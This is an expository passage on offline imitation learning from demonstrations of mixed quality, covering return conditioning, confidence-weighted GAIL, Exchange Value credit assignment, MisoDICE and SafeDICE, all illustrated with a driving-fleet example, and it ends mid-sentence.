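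Paster and colleagues prove that a policy conditioned on a goal consistently achieves it if and only if knowing that a run reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. "No crash" doesn't meet this requirement, because in crash-free journeys a tailgater's gap always turned out to be long enough, whereas on a real road the lorry in front sometimes brakes hard.

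Their remedy, ESPER, automates the averaging over drivers. A network sorts trajectories into clusters, and training rewards it when the cluster helps predict the agent's actions but penalises it when the cluster helps predict the environment's next state. The clusters should therefore reflect how the agent behaved and not how lucky it was. ESPER then replaces each trajectory's return with its cluster's average and trains an ordinary conditioned policy on these averages. On the gambling task it earned the maximum of 1.0, against −0.02 for a Decision Transformer. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048 it scored 0.81 against the Decision Transformer's 0.57, and the Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with a twentieth as many. ESPER needs a good model of how the environment responds, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings.

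Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER ignores chance in the rewards themselves and may merge two very different behaviours that have the same average return. The second objection matters for safety because, if reward and cost are combined in one number, a slow, careful driver and a fast, reckless one can have equal averages, and a policy conditioned on that average will imitate both. Their method conditions on a learned summary of the run's future, which is constrained to contain no information about upcoming rewards or states beyond what the history and current action already provide. They prove that the policy's actual average return then matches the predicted one, provided the environment behaves as it did in the recordings and training is free of error.

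Plain filtering can do badly, as one of Yang and colleagues' tests shows. The test uses a slot machine with two arms. The good arm pays 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, but the recorded player chose the good arm only 10% of the time. Each arm therefore accounts for half the wins, so filtering for wins and conditioning on a win both produce a policy that pulls the two arms equally often. Yang and colleagues' method learned to pull the good arm.

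Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a limit on the damage. Suppose the environment departs from its usual response with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a share $\alpha$ of recorded runs achieved the requested return, and a run lasts $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. The policy then falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $H = 100$, the limit is 12 out of a possible 100. A more ambitious target lowers $\alpha$ and weakens the guarantee.

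In a more favourable reply, Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. This is compatible with the criticism, because Russo compares the conditioned policy with the demonstrator, while the criticism compares it with the best policy. In the slot-machine test, the recorded player wins 18% of the time, the conditioned policy 50% and the best policy 90%. Improving on the demonstrators is therefore a weak guarantee of safety when the demonstrators are reckless.

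The guarantee also applies only to success as the label defines it. Suppose the company keeps journeys that were both fast and free of crashes, and that 60% of reckless journeys are fast but only 20% of careful ones. The reckless share rises from 20% to 42%, and the crash rate almost doubles, to 0.91%. In Russo's terms, the label no longer aligns with the objective. He shows the same effect in a simulation with 100 actions, one of them reliably good and the rest mediocre and erratic. Raising the return threshold for success helps at first, because the reliable action meets it more often than the others. Beyond a certain point, only erratic actions meet the threshold, and performance drops below that of the original data.

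Even with good labels, a policy that imitates successful runs "cannot re-create the luck", as Russo puts it, so on the road it can end up in states that are rare in the filtered recordings. His bound on the effect of training errors grows with this mismatch. The mismatch disappears when nothing outside the agent is random, as when a language model writes text, because adding a given word to a text always gives the same longer text. This condition would usually not hold for an agent that sends commands to other people's software.

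Scoring an action by its estimated advantage reduces the effect of luck, to the extent that the estimate is accurate. The advantage is how much better things go on average after the action than after the demonstrators' usual choice. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) proposed conditioning on advantage as well as on raw returns, and robot researchers have since used advantage labels.

### Confidence scores on a fraction of the data

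Having experts judge every step would avoid the luck problem but cost too much. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, showed how to use judgements on only a small part of the data. Their confidence score $r(s,a)$ is the probability that a step came from an optimal demonstrator. They suggest using the share of raters who call the step optimal, or one rater's mark between 0 and 1 in increments of 0.1. The raters need not be able to perform the task themselves, just as basketball fans can recognise good play without being able to play well.

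If a share $\alpha$ of all recorded steps is optimal, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of optimal steps as

$$p_{\text{opt}}(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{\alpha}\,p(s,a),$$

where $p$ is the distribution of all recorded steps. Weighting each step by $r/\alpha$ therefore turns the mixture into the good part alone. With $\alpha = 1/3$, a step with confidence 0.9 counts 2.7 times and a step with confidence 0.1 counts 0.3 times. Unlike the crash filter, this recovers the careful drivers' behaviour exactly, provided that the scores are exact.

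Both of their methods build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrators' steps from the agent's, and the agent receives a reward for steps the classifier mistakes for the demonstrators'. This pushes the agent's visitation distribution towards that of the demonstrations. The agent has to act during training, so the car company would need a simulator.

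The first method, 2IWIL, starts by extending the scores to the unlabelled steps. A step with confidence $r$ counts as a fraction $r$ of a good example and $1-r$ of a bad one, so if $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the classifier's losses for calling it good and bad, the step contributes

$$r\,\ell_+ + (1-r)\,\ell_- = r\,(\ell_+ - \ell_-) + \ell_-.$$

The last term contains no score, so unlabelled steps can help estimate it. 2IWIL trains a classifier with this loss, uses it to predict the missing scores, and runs GAIL with the weights $r/\alpha$.

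Errors in predicted scores carry over into the policy, and IC-GAIL avoids this by not predicting scores. It blends the agent's steps with poor steps, in the proportion in which poor steps occur in the recordings, and trains the agent until the blend is indistinguishable from the recordings. Both contain the same poor part, so the agent's steps must match the optimal ones. The scored steps, weighted by $1-r$, stand in for the poor steps. When $\alpha$ is small, the agent makes up little of the blend and learns slowly, so Wu and colleagues fixed its share at 70%, which speeds up learning but biases the objective.

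The guarantees concern the classifiers. With high probability, the error of 2IWIL's score predictor is at most a sum of terms that shrink as the data grow, including one proportional to

$$\frac{3-b}{\sqrt{n_c}} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{n_u}},$$

where $n_c$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of scored and unlabelled steps and $b$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the unlabelled ones. Even with endless unlabelled data the sum stays above $2/\sqrt{n_c}$, so the guarantee always depends on having enough scored steps. A similar bound covers IC-GAIL's classifier for a fixed agent. Neither bound says how well the finished policy performs, let alone how safely.

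The experiments used five simulated robots that learn to move forwards. One third of the demonstrations came from a fully trained policy and the rest from two half-trained versions of it. A classifier, standing in for human raters, scored 20% of the steps. Both methods beat ordinary GAIL by a wide margin on the same demonstrations, and IC-GAIL came close to the fully trained policy on four of the five robots. Using only the scored steps was not enough, and performance rose as Wu and colleagues added unscored ones.

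They also added random noise to the scores, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2, and found little effect. This does not show that the method would tolerate a lenient judge. Independent errors tend to cancel out over thousands of steps, but a lenient judge's errors all go in the same direction. A judge that passes most unsafe steps would raise their weights throughout the dataset, and more data would not correct this. The poor demonstrations were also clumsy rather than dangerous, and success was measured by reward, not safety.

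*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) introduces a framework that learns the scores and the policy together. It evaluates the current policy with a separate "outer" loss and adjusts the scores to improve the policy. Somebody still has to define what counts as good, but through the outer loss instead of the scores.

### Weights without scores

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, dispense with scores altogether. They first ask which weights would improve most on the demonstrators without moving too far from them, and arrive at $w = e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the advantage of an action and $\beta$ controls the distance. Nobody has told the learner the advantages, so their method, WGAIL, infers the weights from two things that GAIL already computes, the classifier's output $D$ and the agent's own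 policy $\pi_\theta$:

$$w(s,a) = \left[\left(\frac{1}{D(s,a)}-1\right)\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]^{\frac{1}{\beta+1}}.$$

This depends on assuming that an action's advantage equals the logarithm of how often the demonstrators take it, which treats common actions as good ones. Substituting this into the weight gives a target policy proportional to $\pi_0(a \mid s)^{1+1/\beta}$, which exaggerates whatever the majority does. With $\beta = 1$, if 90% of demonstrators brake at a yellow light, the target policy brakes 98.8% of the time, and if 60% speed on a given road, it speeds 69% of the time.

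WGAIL works well when most demonstrations are good, or when the good ones at least form a clear pattern. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, with half the demonstrations from a fully trained policy, WGAIL's agent travelled 182 units, compared with 114 for GAIL and 178 for the fully trained policy. 2IWIL reached 130, but Wang and colleagues gave it one score for each source of demonstrations instead of a score for each step. When good demonstrations made up an eighth of the data or less, both WGAIL and GAIL failed. On five Atari games, WGAIL's gains over GAIL were mostly small.

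### The price of a strict threshold

When a mild filter barely changes the policy, a stricter one may change it more, but it leaves less data to learn from. If the filter keeps only the best fraction $\rho$ of $N$ trajectories, the policy learns from $\rho N$ of them. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound, the part of the error due to limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of that number, so keeping the best sixteenth of the trajectories doubles that part.

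For long tasks, $\rho$ may have to be tiny. If drivers had an independent 10% chance of running each light, 10,000 recorded journeys past a hundred lights would probably not include a faultless one, although about 90% of the individual decisions would be correct. Scoring each decision separately would keep the correct ones. Filtering by whole journeys also can't combine the good first half of one journey with the good second half of another.

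Conditioning uses all $N$ trajectories, so the policy can still learn how the car handles from the low-scoring ones. But it can fail when high-return trajectories are too rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point that had to reach a goal surrounded by a ring of penalties, and trained policies on recordings of the point wandering at random. Almost every trajectory that reached the goal spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so positive returns were extremely rare. Policies conditioned on a high return never learned to achieve a positive return.

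A strict safety filter also removes demonstrations from the states where a policy most needs guidance. Suppose that in 100 recorded journeys the driver gets within two metres of a lorry at motorway speed, and in five of them the driver eases off and drops back. A filter that rejects any journey with such a moment deletes all 100, including the five recoveries. A policy that later drifts into that position has no example to copy.

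Filtering by outcome keeps the recoveries but can make them only slightly more likely. Since $p(\text{good} \mid s,a)$ is at most 1, the filtered policy can't take an action with probability above $\pi_0(a \mid s)/p(\text{good} \mid s)$. If 90% of the journeys that pass through this position end without incident, the probability of dropping back can rise from 5% to at most 5.6%, even if dropping back is always safe.

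In theory, weighting individual steps avoids both problems. Only the relative weights within a state affect the ideal policy there, so if each recovery has weight 0.05 and each step of continued tailgating has weight 0.0005, the policy drops back 84% of the time. A single weight for the whole journey would lower the weight of the recovery along with that of the tailgating. In practice, a network of limited size may fit the demonstrations poorly in a state where all the weights are low.

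### States with no recordings

A policy's behaviour in a state that the recordings don't contain depends on the network, the training procedure and which recorded states the new one resembles. This theory doesn't determine that behaviour, because such a state adds nothing to the training loss, whatever the scores.

The guarantees exclude these cases by assumption. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound for limited data requires a fixed limit on how many times more often the policy visits any state than the demonstrators did. If the policy drives in snow and the demonstrators never did, no such limit exists. Yang and colleagues assume that the environment responds as it did in the recordings, which is false on ice, where the same brake pressure stops the car much later. Brun and Sun's process, however often it is repeated, finds the best policy only among recorded actions. If no recorded driver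 pulled over for an ambulance, $\pi_0$ is zero for that action and stays zero when multiplied by any score. A real network may still pull over, or do something worse, because it generalises from similar situations in ways that these formulas don't describe.

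## Experiments with groups: finding who caused a good or bad outcome

In the theory so far, each journey has one driver and its own score. Traffic data often cover many drivers at once. For example, a camera above a junction records every car that passes, and the number of incidents in an hour of footage is a single score for all the drivers. Franzmeyer and colleagues developed their desirability score for this kind of data. *Who to imitate*, the 2023 workshop version of their work, uses the term "desired value function" for the rule that assigns the desirability score.

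The easiest way to use such scores is group filtering, which keeps the best-scoring recordings and copies everyone in them. This can copy a reckless driver whom the others avoided, or discard a careful one because somebody else ran a red light. To choose whom to copy, the company has to solve the credit assignment problem, which means working out how much each driver contributed to the shared result.

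### From the Shapley value to the Exchange Value

The standard solution in economics is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. Imagine the members of a group arriving one at a time in random order. Each gets credit for the change in the group's score when they arrive, and the Shapley value is a member's average credit over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents and $v(S)$ is the score of a group $S$, agent $i$ receives

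$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. If an empty group scores zero, the credits add up to the score of the full group. An agent whose arrival never changes the score gets zero credit.

Every term in the formula compares a group with the same group plus one member, so using it requires scores for groups of every size. But many activities have a fixed group size. For example, if the recordings show two cars merging, removing one car leaves no merge to score. *A model-based restricted shapley value to measure the players' contribution* (2026) describes the same problem in football, where only groups of exactly 11 players have a score. It therefore focuses on the players who took part in the passing before a shot, a group whose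 size varies.

Franzmeyer and colleagues replace a member instead of adding one. Suppose every group has $m$ members. Pick another agent $j$ at random, then pick $m-1$ companions $C$ at random from everyone else. The Exchange Value is the average difference between having $i$ and having $j$ in the remaining place:

$$EV_i = \mathbb{E}_{j,\,C}\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C \cup \{j\})\big].$$

In the first term, $C \cup \{i\}$ is a random group that includes $i$, and in the second, $C \cup \{j\}$ is a random group that doesn't. The Exchange Value is therefore the average score of all groups with $i$ minus the average score of all groups without $i$. All of these groups have the same size.

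When groups of every size do exist, the two values are linearly related. Let $a_k$ be the average score of groups of $k$ agents that include $i$, and $b_k$ the average for those that don't. Sorting the terms of the Shapley formula by group size gives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(a_k - b_{k-1}).$$

Here $a_n$ is the score of the full group, $v(N)$, and $b_0$ is the score of the empty group, which is zero. The remaining terms pair up as $a_k - b_k$, and each pair is the Exchange Value for groups of size $k$. Averaging the Exchange Value over the sizes from 1 to $n-1$ therefore gives

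$$EV_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\phi_i - \frac{v(N)}{n}\right).$$

The Exchange Value is the Shapley value minus an equal share of the total, with the difference multiplied by a factor slightly above 1. Both values rank the agents in the same order, but Exchange Values always add up to zero across the pool.

### Four drivers observed in pairs

Suppose the company has one recording of each possible pair of four drivers, A, B, C and D, and scores it as minus the number of incidents. The scores are AB 0, AC −1, AD −3, BC −1, BD −3 and CD −4. The Exchange Values follow from two averages for each driver:

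| Driver | Average score with the driver | Average score without the driver | Exchange Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4/3 | −8/3 | 4/3 |
| B | −4/3 | −8/3 | 4/3 |
| C | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| D | −10/3 | −2/3 | −8/3 |

In this example the incidents add up, with C causing one per recording, D three, and A and B none. If that also held for other group sizes, all four drivers together would score −4 and the Shapley values would be 0, 0, −1 and −3. The linear relation then gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(0+1) = \tfrac{4}{3}$ for A and B, $\tfrac{4}{3}(-1+1) = 0$ for C and $\tfrac{4}{3}(-3+1) = -\tfrac{8}{3}$ for D, as in the table.

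C's value of zero means that replacing C with a random other driver would make no difference on average, because the other three also average one incident each. It doesn't mean that C is safe, since C causes an incident in every recording. An Exchange Value measures a driver against the pool, so half the drivers in a reckless pool could have positive values.

The training method, EV2BC, applies behaviour cloning only to agents whose Exchange Value exceeds a threshold $c$. Its loss is

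$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[EV_i > c] \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $D_i$ contains all the recorded steps of agent $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is filtering by person instead of by recording.

With $c = 0$, EV2BC copies A and B in all their recordings. Each appears in three, so the policy learns from six trajectories. Keeping only the best group, AB, selects the same two drivers but leaves only two trajectories. The other four show a careful driver next to C or D, for example A making room when D cuts in. A strict filter on whole recordings discards these, just as it discards the recoveries from tailgating.

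The company could get six trajectories by relaxing the group filter to keep the three best recordings, AB, AC and BC, but C would then supply two of the six. EV2BC would also copy C if the threshold were too low. At $c = -0.5$, C would supply three of the nine trajectories. Because Exchange Values are relative, no single threshold guarantees an acceptable incident rate in every pool. The company would still have to check how often the selected drivers are involved in incidents.

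### Missing groups and missing names

Real data never contain every possible group. A pool of 100 drivers can form 3,921,225 groups of four, and a camera will record only a tiny fraction of them. Comparing the averages of the available groups can give the wrong ranking, even if every score is exact.

This happens with the four drivers if the recording of A with B is missing. A's remaining recordings average −2, and those without A average −8/3, so A's estimated value falls to 2/3. The recordings with C still average −2, but those without C now average −3 because the best of them is gone. C's estimate rises to 1, so C appears to be the best driver in the pool.

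Franzmeyer and colleagues deal with missing groups by clustering the agents. If A and B drive the same way, a recording of one is also evidence about the other, and the number of distinct groups to observe falls sharply. Treating A and B as one type leaves three pairings of different types, with scores of −1, −3 and −4, and all three are in the data. The estimates then come out in the right order:

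| Driver | All six pairs | AB missing | AB missing, A and B as one type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| D | −2.67 | −2.33 | −2.50 |

The method has no information about which drivers belong together. *Who to imitate* describes it as choosing the clusters that maximise the variance of the estimated Exchange Values. Mixing careful and reckless drivers in one cluster averages their values, so the largest variance should come from clusters whose members are alike. This works in the example, where merging A with B gives a variance of 3.4 across the four drivers. Merging either of them with C or D gives at most 2.1, and merging C with D leaves nothing to compare.

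A large spread can also come from noise. If each driver appears only a few times, the method can increase the variance by putting the lucky drivers in one cluster and the unlucky ones in another. The criterion is therefore more reliable with few clusters and many recordings in each.

In the extreme case, anonymisation gives every driver a new identifier in each recording. Each identifier then appears only once, and everyone in a recording gets the same Exchange Value. Ranking the identifiers would be the same as ranking the recordings, so EV2BC would become group filtering. Maximising the variance alone can't fix this, because it could put everyone from the good recordings in one cluster and everyone from the bad ones in another.

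The solution is to use the agents' behaviour as well as their groups' outcomes. Drivers who keep similar distances and brake at similar points can share a cluster even if nobody knows whether they are the same person. The result then depends on which features describe the behaviour. If they leave out following distance, a tailgater and a careful driver may look alike, and their cluster will get the average of their values.

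### Cooking, shared resources and StarCraft

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their methods on three games. In Tragedy of the Commons, agents draw on a shared resource, so one greedy agent can leave everybody worse off, and the scores measured resources. In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen, and the score depends on the soups they make. The Overcooked data came from human players and simulated cooks, including some simulated cooks that worked against their partners. In StarCraft, a team of units fights an enemy team, and the score was the game's own reward.

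They compared EV2BC with cloning everyone, with group filtering and with offline reinforcement learning, which uses the recorded rewards as well as the actions. Overall, EV2BC's policies outperformed these baselines. The comparison with group filtering is the most informative, because both methods use the same scores and kind of training and differ only in whose behaviour they copy.

An exception in Overcooked was the Coordination Ring kitchen with adversarial data, where group filtering scored 14.6 and EV2BC scored 12.4. This may be because one saboteur can ruin a two-cook kitchen, so nearly every high-scoring pair consists of two cooperative cooks. Group filtering would then select almost only cooperative demonstrations without credit assignment, and errors in the estimated Exchange Values could only make EV2BC worse.

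The Exchange Value should have a greater advantage over filtering by group score when teams are larger. Suppose half of all players are good, teams form at random, and a team's score depends on how many good players it has. In teams of two, the best quarter of teams have no poor players. In teams of six, only one team in 64 has all good players, and six in 64 have exactly one poor player. If a group filter keeps these seven in 64, the best 11% of teams, one in seven of the copied players is poor. Keeping only the teams with no poor players would discard 98% of the data.

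In the StarCraft experiment, Franzmeyer and colleagues picked agents only from groups that already had high scores, so the comparison shows what choosing individuals adds after group filtering. It doesn't show that Exchange Values could find good players in losing teams. In the four-driver example, most of the extra data comes from good drivers in low-scoring groups.

None of the scores measured safety. The case of drivers and incidents is an illustration, and Franzmeyer and colleagues did not train a driving policy. This matters because nearly every kitchen game produces an informative score, whereas most traffic recordings contain no incident. The researchers also tested the policies in the environments that produced the demonstrations, so the results apply only to familiar situations.

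### When a value blames the wrong person

The Exchange Value assumes that the rest of an agent's group is a random sample of the other agents, but recorded groups are seldom random. Football coaches, for example, choose line-ups based on tactics and players' roles, as *A model-based restricted shapley value* points out, so many combinations never occur. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (2020) warns that data on team performance are often observational, so estimates of a player's value may be biased.

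Suppose two drivers are equally careful, but one works during rush hour, when recordings average two incidents, and the other works in mid-morning, when they average 0.2. Comparing averages will make the first driver look worse by roughly 1.8 incidents per recording. The company could compare drivers within the same hour and place, but it would then have fewer recordings for each comparison.

Franzmeyer and colleagues warn against using Exchange Values to judge people, and the rush-hour driver shows one good reason why. An error like this wastes some good demonstrations if the values are used only to select training data, but an employer or insurer who used them would penalize the driver for other people's incidents.

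With software agents, researchers can run the missing comparison directly. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) considers teams in which one language model plans and others carry out parts of the task. Computing exact Shapley values for every agent would take too much computation, so its method, SHARP, approximates a worker's credit as the score of a run minus the score of the same run without that worker. The planner receives a multiple of its workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. This part of the planner's reward is therefore the same whether it gives work to a harmful agent or a useless one.

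*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes splitting a team's score by Shapley values and keeping the negative ones, so that agents who lower the team's performance receive a penalty. Either approach requires knowing how the team would have done with different members. Researchers can rerun a team of language models or a traffic simulation with one member left out, but the company can't repeat last Tuesday's rush hour without driver D.

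### People who are careful only some of the time

EV2BC either keeps or discards all of a person's demonstrations. This works if people behave consistently, which Franzmeyer and colleagues assume. A driver who is careful by day but tailgates at night can still have a high Exchange Value if most of the recordings are from daytime. EV2BC would then imitate the night driving too. If few of the other selected drivers drive at night, the policy may learn from this person to tailgate at night.

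Splitting each driver's recordings by time of day would help if the company knew that time of day mattered. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) takes a more general approach and models each demonstrator as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal behaviour. A person's expertise is the probability that they choose actions in line with a hidden optimal policy. The method needs no labels for demonstrators or their actions. It jointly estimates each person's expertise and a score for every state-action pair, so it can score a person's good decisions highly without doing the same for their bad ones.

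The method's first stage uses only the recordings. The second stage alternates between training the policy and improving the scoring model, because scores learned offline can be wrong in states the new policy reaches. This stage runs online, so it needs a simulator or a safe place to practise.

### Good replacements can make a bad fleet

The Exchange Value has another limit, even if the data are complete and everyone is consistent. It measures the effect of putting one agent into the existing pool, but a company that trains a policy may install it in every car, and the copies will then meet each other.

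In one example, two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. They come from a pool of ten drivers, two pushy and eight hesitant. If a pushy driver meets a hesitant one, the pushy one goes first and the score is 0. Two hesitant drivers confuse each other and score −1. Two pushy drivers score −5.

A pushy driver's groups average −0.56, because eight of the nine possible partners are hesitant. Groups without that driver average −0.78, so the driver's Exchange Value is 0.22. For a hesitant driver, the averages are −0.78 and −0.72, so the value is −0.06. EV2BC with a threshold of zero therefore copies only the pushy drivers. Two cars running the new policy would score −5 whenever they met, compared with an average of −0.73 over all 45 pairs in the original pool.

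The values in this example correctly show which single replacement would help, but not which policy would be good for everyone to follow. If the interaction between agents matters this much, the company has to test groups of copies together before it relies on the policy.

### Sharing one weight among the whole team

A method can also learn from group data without giving any member a separate value. *MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) starts from unlabelled demonstrations by cooperating teams, some expert and some poor. It first ranks whole team trajectories, then trains all the agents by weighted behaviour cloning, with the same weight for every agent at a given step.

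To rank trajectories from the StarCraft tasks, Bui and colleagues first had GPT-4o compare 2,000 random pairs per task. For each pair, GPT-4o received descriptions of both trajectories, including the units' health, positions, deaths and actions, and chose the one with the better play. The researchers expected errors in these choices, so they used the judgements to train a second model, O-MAPL, which estimates the value of individual steps from preferences between trajectories. They then added up the rewards implied by these estimates for each trajectory, and the trajectories with the highest totals formed the "expert" set.

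The second stage looks for a team policy whose visitation distribution is close to that of the expert set, with a small penalty for moving away from the data as a whole:

$$\min_\pi\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_E) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_U).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, $d_E$ is the distribution in the expert set, $d_U$ is the distribution in all the data, and $\alpha$ was 0.05 in the experiments. Solving this problem gives a weight for each joint step,

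$$w = \exp\left(\frac{A}{1+\alpha} - 1\right).$$

The quantity $A$ is higher when a step is more common in the expert set than in the whole dataset, and when it leads to states from which the team can keep behaving like the experts. For example, if two steps lead to equally good states, but the first is twice as common in the expert set as in the whole dataset and the second is only half as common, the first gets 3.7 times the weight of the second.

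Sharing the weight can still assign credit to individual actions, provided that the drivers choose independently in a given state. If A brakes while D accelerates into the same gap, the joint step gets a low weight, which counts against A's braking. But drivers also brake like A next to careful drivers, in steps with high weights. Averaged over many steps, the partner's influence is the same whether A brakes or not, so it cancels out. Similarly, Bui and colleagues prove that if the recorded agents act independently given the state, and the team's reward and value are weighted sums over its members, each agent's best policy depends only on its own values and its own recorded behaviour. Because credit goes to actions, this approach doesn't require people to be consistent in the way that EV2BC does.

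The experiments tested this cancellation only weakly. For each task, Bui and colleagues mixed 200 expert trajectories with 1,000 poor ones, but quality was set for the whole team, so the method probably never had to pick a good agent out of a bad team. The agents' actions in such data are also not independent, since one member's skilful move is a sign that the others are skilled too.

MisoDICE had the highest average return on 18 of 19 StarCraft tasks and tied with a simplified version of itself on the other. On the task with five Protoss units on each side, it scored 12.4, compared with 9.2 for cloning all the data and 10.9 for a method that trained each agent separately. That method scored lower than MisoDICE on all 19 tasks, which suggests that training the team together helped even though each agent ended up with its own policy.

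Ordinary cloning usually did worse with a hard filter. On that Protoss task, cloning only the trajectories in the expert set scored 10.2, while giving half the weight to that set and half to all the data scored 11.7. The mixture did better on 16 of the 19 tasks, although five-sixths of the data were poor. The filter may have left too few demonstrations, or the ranking may have let some poor ones through. MisoDICE itself generally worked best when the expert set held about 200 trajectories, the true number of expert ones, but the company would not know that number for its drivers.

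The method also depends on a judge that can evaluate the task. GPT-4o could not give meaningful preferences for simulated robots whose parts act as separate agents, so Bui and colleagues used rules to generate the correct preferences instead. They limit MisoDICE to cooperative settings, in which all the agents share one reward. Drivers all want to avoid crashes, but they compete for gaps and parking spaces, so a trajectory that is good for one driver may be bad for another.

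## Simulation experiments: steering a policy away from flagged demonstrations

The methods so far use scores to choose what a policy copies. The company may also hold journeys that the policy should never copy, such as dashcam recordings from cars that crashed. In *SafeDICE*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out that such recordings often accumulate naturally. Their method learns from a small flagged set and a much larger unlabelled one, without rewards, costs or any demonstrations certified as good.

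### Why distance from bad driving is a poor goal

The obvious approach is to make the policy as different as possible from the flagged drivers. Researchers usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_N) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,\log\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_N(s,a)},$$

where $d_\pi$ is the policy's visitation distribution and $d_N$ is that of the flagged demonstrations. This divergence has no upper limit. If the policy spends even 1% of its time on steps that no flagged driver took, the divergence is infinite, and it stays infinite if the policy tailgates for the other 99%. Training to increase it can therefore blow up, as Jang and colleagues warn, without making the car any safer.

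Steps that are missing from the flagged data aren't necessarily safe. If no flagged driver drove on the pavement, driving there counts as very different from tailgating. A second term that keeps the policy close to the unlabelled data would rule out driving on the pavement. The divergence from the flagged data could still become infinite, because the careful drivers in the unlabelled data also take steps that the flagged drivers never took.

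Jang and colleagues tested a simple penalty of this kind, adapted from a language-model method called DExperts. They trained a policy to clone the unlabelled demonstrations while giving the flagged actions a negative weight. Even with the penalty's strength tuned for the best performance, the average cost was about the same as for plain cloning on four of five simulated tasks, and higher on the fifth.

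### SafeDICE: subtracting the flagged part

SafeDICE does not maximise a distance. It treats the unlabelled data as a mixture of safe and flagged behaviour and estimates what is left after removing the flagged part. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled data comes from the flagged kind of driving, then

$$d_U = (1-\alpha)\,d_P + \alpha\, d_N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_P = \frac{d_U - \alpha\, d_N}{1-\alpha},$$

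where $d_U$ is the distribution in the unlabelled data and $d_P$ is the distribution of safe behaviour. The company can estimate $d_U$ and $d_N$ from its recordings, but it doesn't know $\alpha$.

Suppose there are only three state-action pairs, which correspond to keeping a long gap, keeping a medium gap and tailgating, and that the true $\alpha$ is 0.3:

| Pair | Safe | Flagged | Unlabelled | Unlabelled ÷ flagged | SafeDICE's estimate of safe |
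|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long gap | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.450 | 4.50 | 0.607 |
| Medium gap | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 1.67 | 0.393 |
| Tailgating | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.217 | 0.31 | 0 |

If $\alpha$ were above 0.31, the formula would give tailgating a negative share. The smallest ratio in the fifth column is therefore the largest $\alpha$ consistent with the data, and SafeDICE uses it. This value is slightly too high because safe drivers also tailgate 1% of the time, and the method attributes that 1% to the flagged drivers. The error is on the cautious side, since the estimate removes tailgating completely.

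Jang and colleagues prove an upper limit on this error. Let $\epsilon$ be the smallest ratio of safe to flagged shares, which is $0.01/0.70$, or about 0.014, in the example. The total variation distance between the true and estimated safe distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences) is at most $\epsilon$. The paper gives a slightly lower limit, $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, because of a sign error in the proof. The distance in the example is 0.010, which is within both limits. The guarantee is strong if flagged drivers often do something that safe drivers almost never do. If safe drivers did everything at least half as often as flagged drivers, $\epsilon$ would be at least 0.5 and the guarantee would be nearly useless.

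Subtraction can make much better use of a crash record than deletion can. In the earlier example, deleting the 48 journeys that ended in a crash barely lowered the reckless share. SafeDICE would instead use the 48 as a sample of reckless driving and subtract that pattern from the other 9,952 journeys. If the crashed journeys were typical of their kind, reckless or careful, the distributions were known exactly, and reckless drivers had at least one habit that careful drivers never show, this would remove all the reckless driving, even with a few careful journeys among the 48. With only 48 journeys, the estimates would be far from exact.

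### From ratios to a policy

SafeDICE trains a classifier $c(s,a)$ to tell flagged steps from unlabelled ones, and uses its output to estimate the ratios. A perfect classifier would output $d_N/(d_U+d_N)$, so the ratio of unlabelled to flagged is $1/c - 1$. The method sets $\alpha$ to the smallest ratio among the unlabelled steps, minus 0.00001 so that no estimate is exactly zero. Each step then gets a reward $r(s,a)$, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its estimated share of safe behaviour to its share of the unlabelled data. In the example, the rewards are 0.30, 0.17 and about −10.

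Because $\alpha$ depends on a minimum, one low estimate anywhere in the data reduces it for every step. If the classifier estimated the smallest ratio as 0.1 instead of 0.31, the estimated safe distribution would include 16% tailgating.

The estimated distribution may also be one that no policy can achieve, so SafeDICE looks for the attainable distribution closest to it. A network assigns a number $\nu(s)$ to each state, and training minimises

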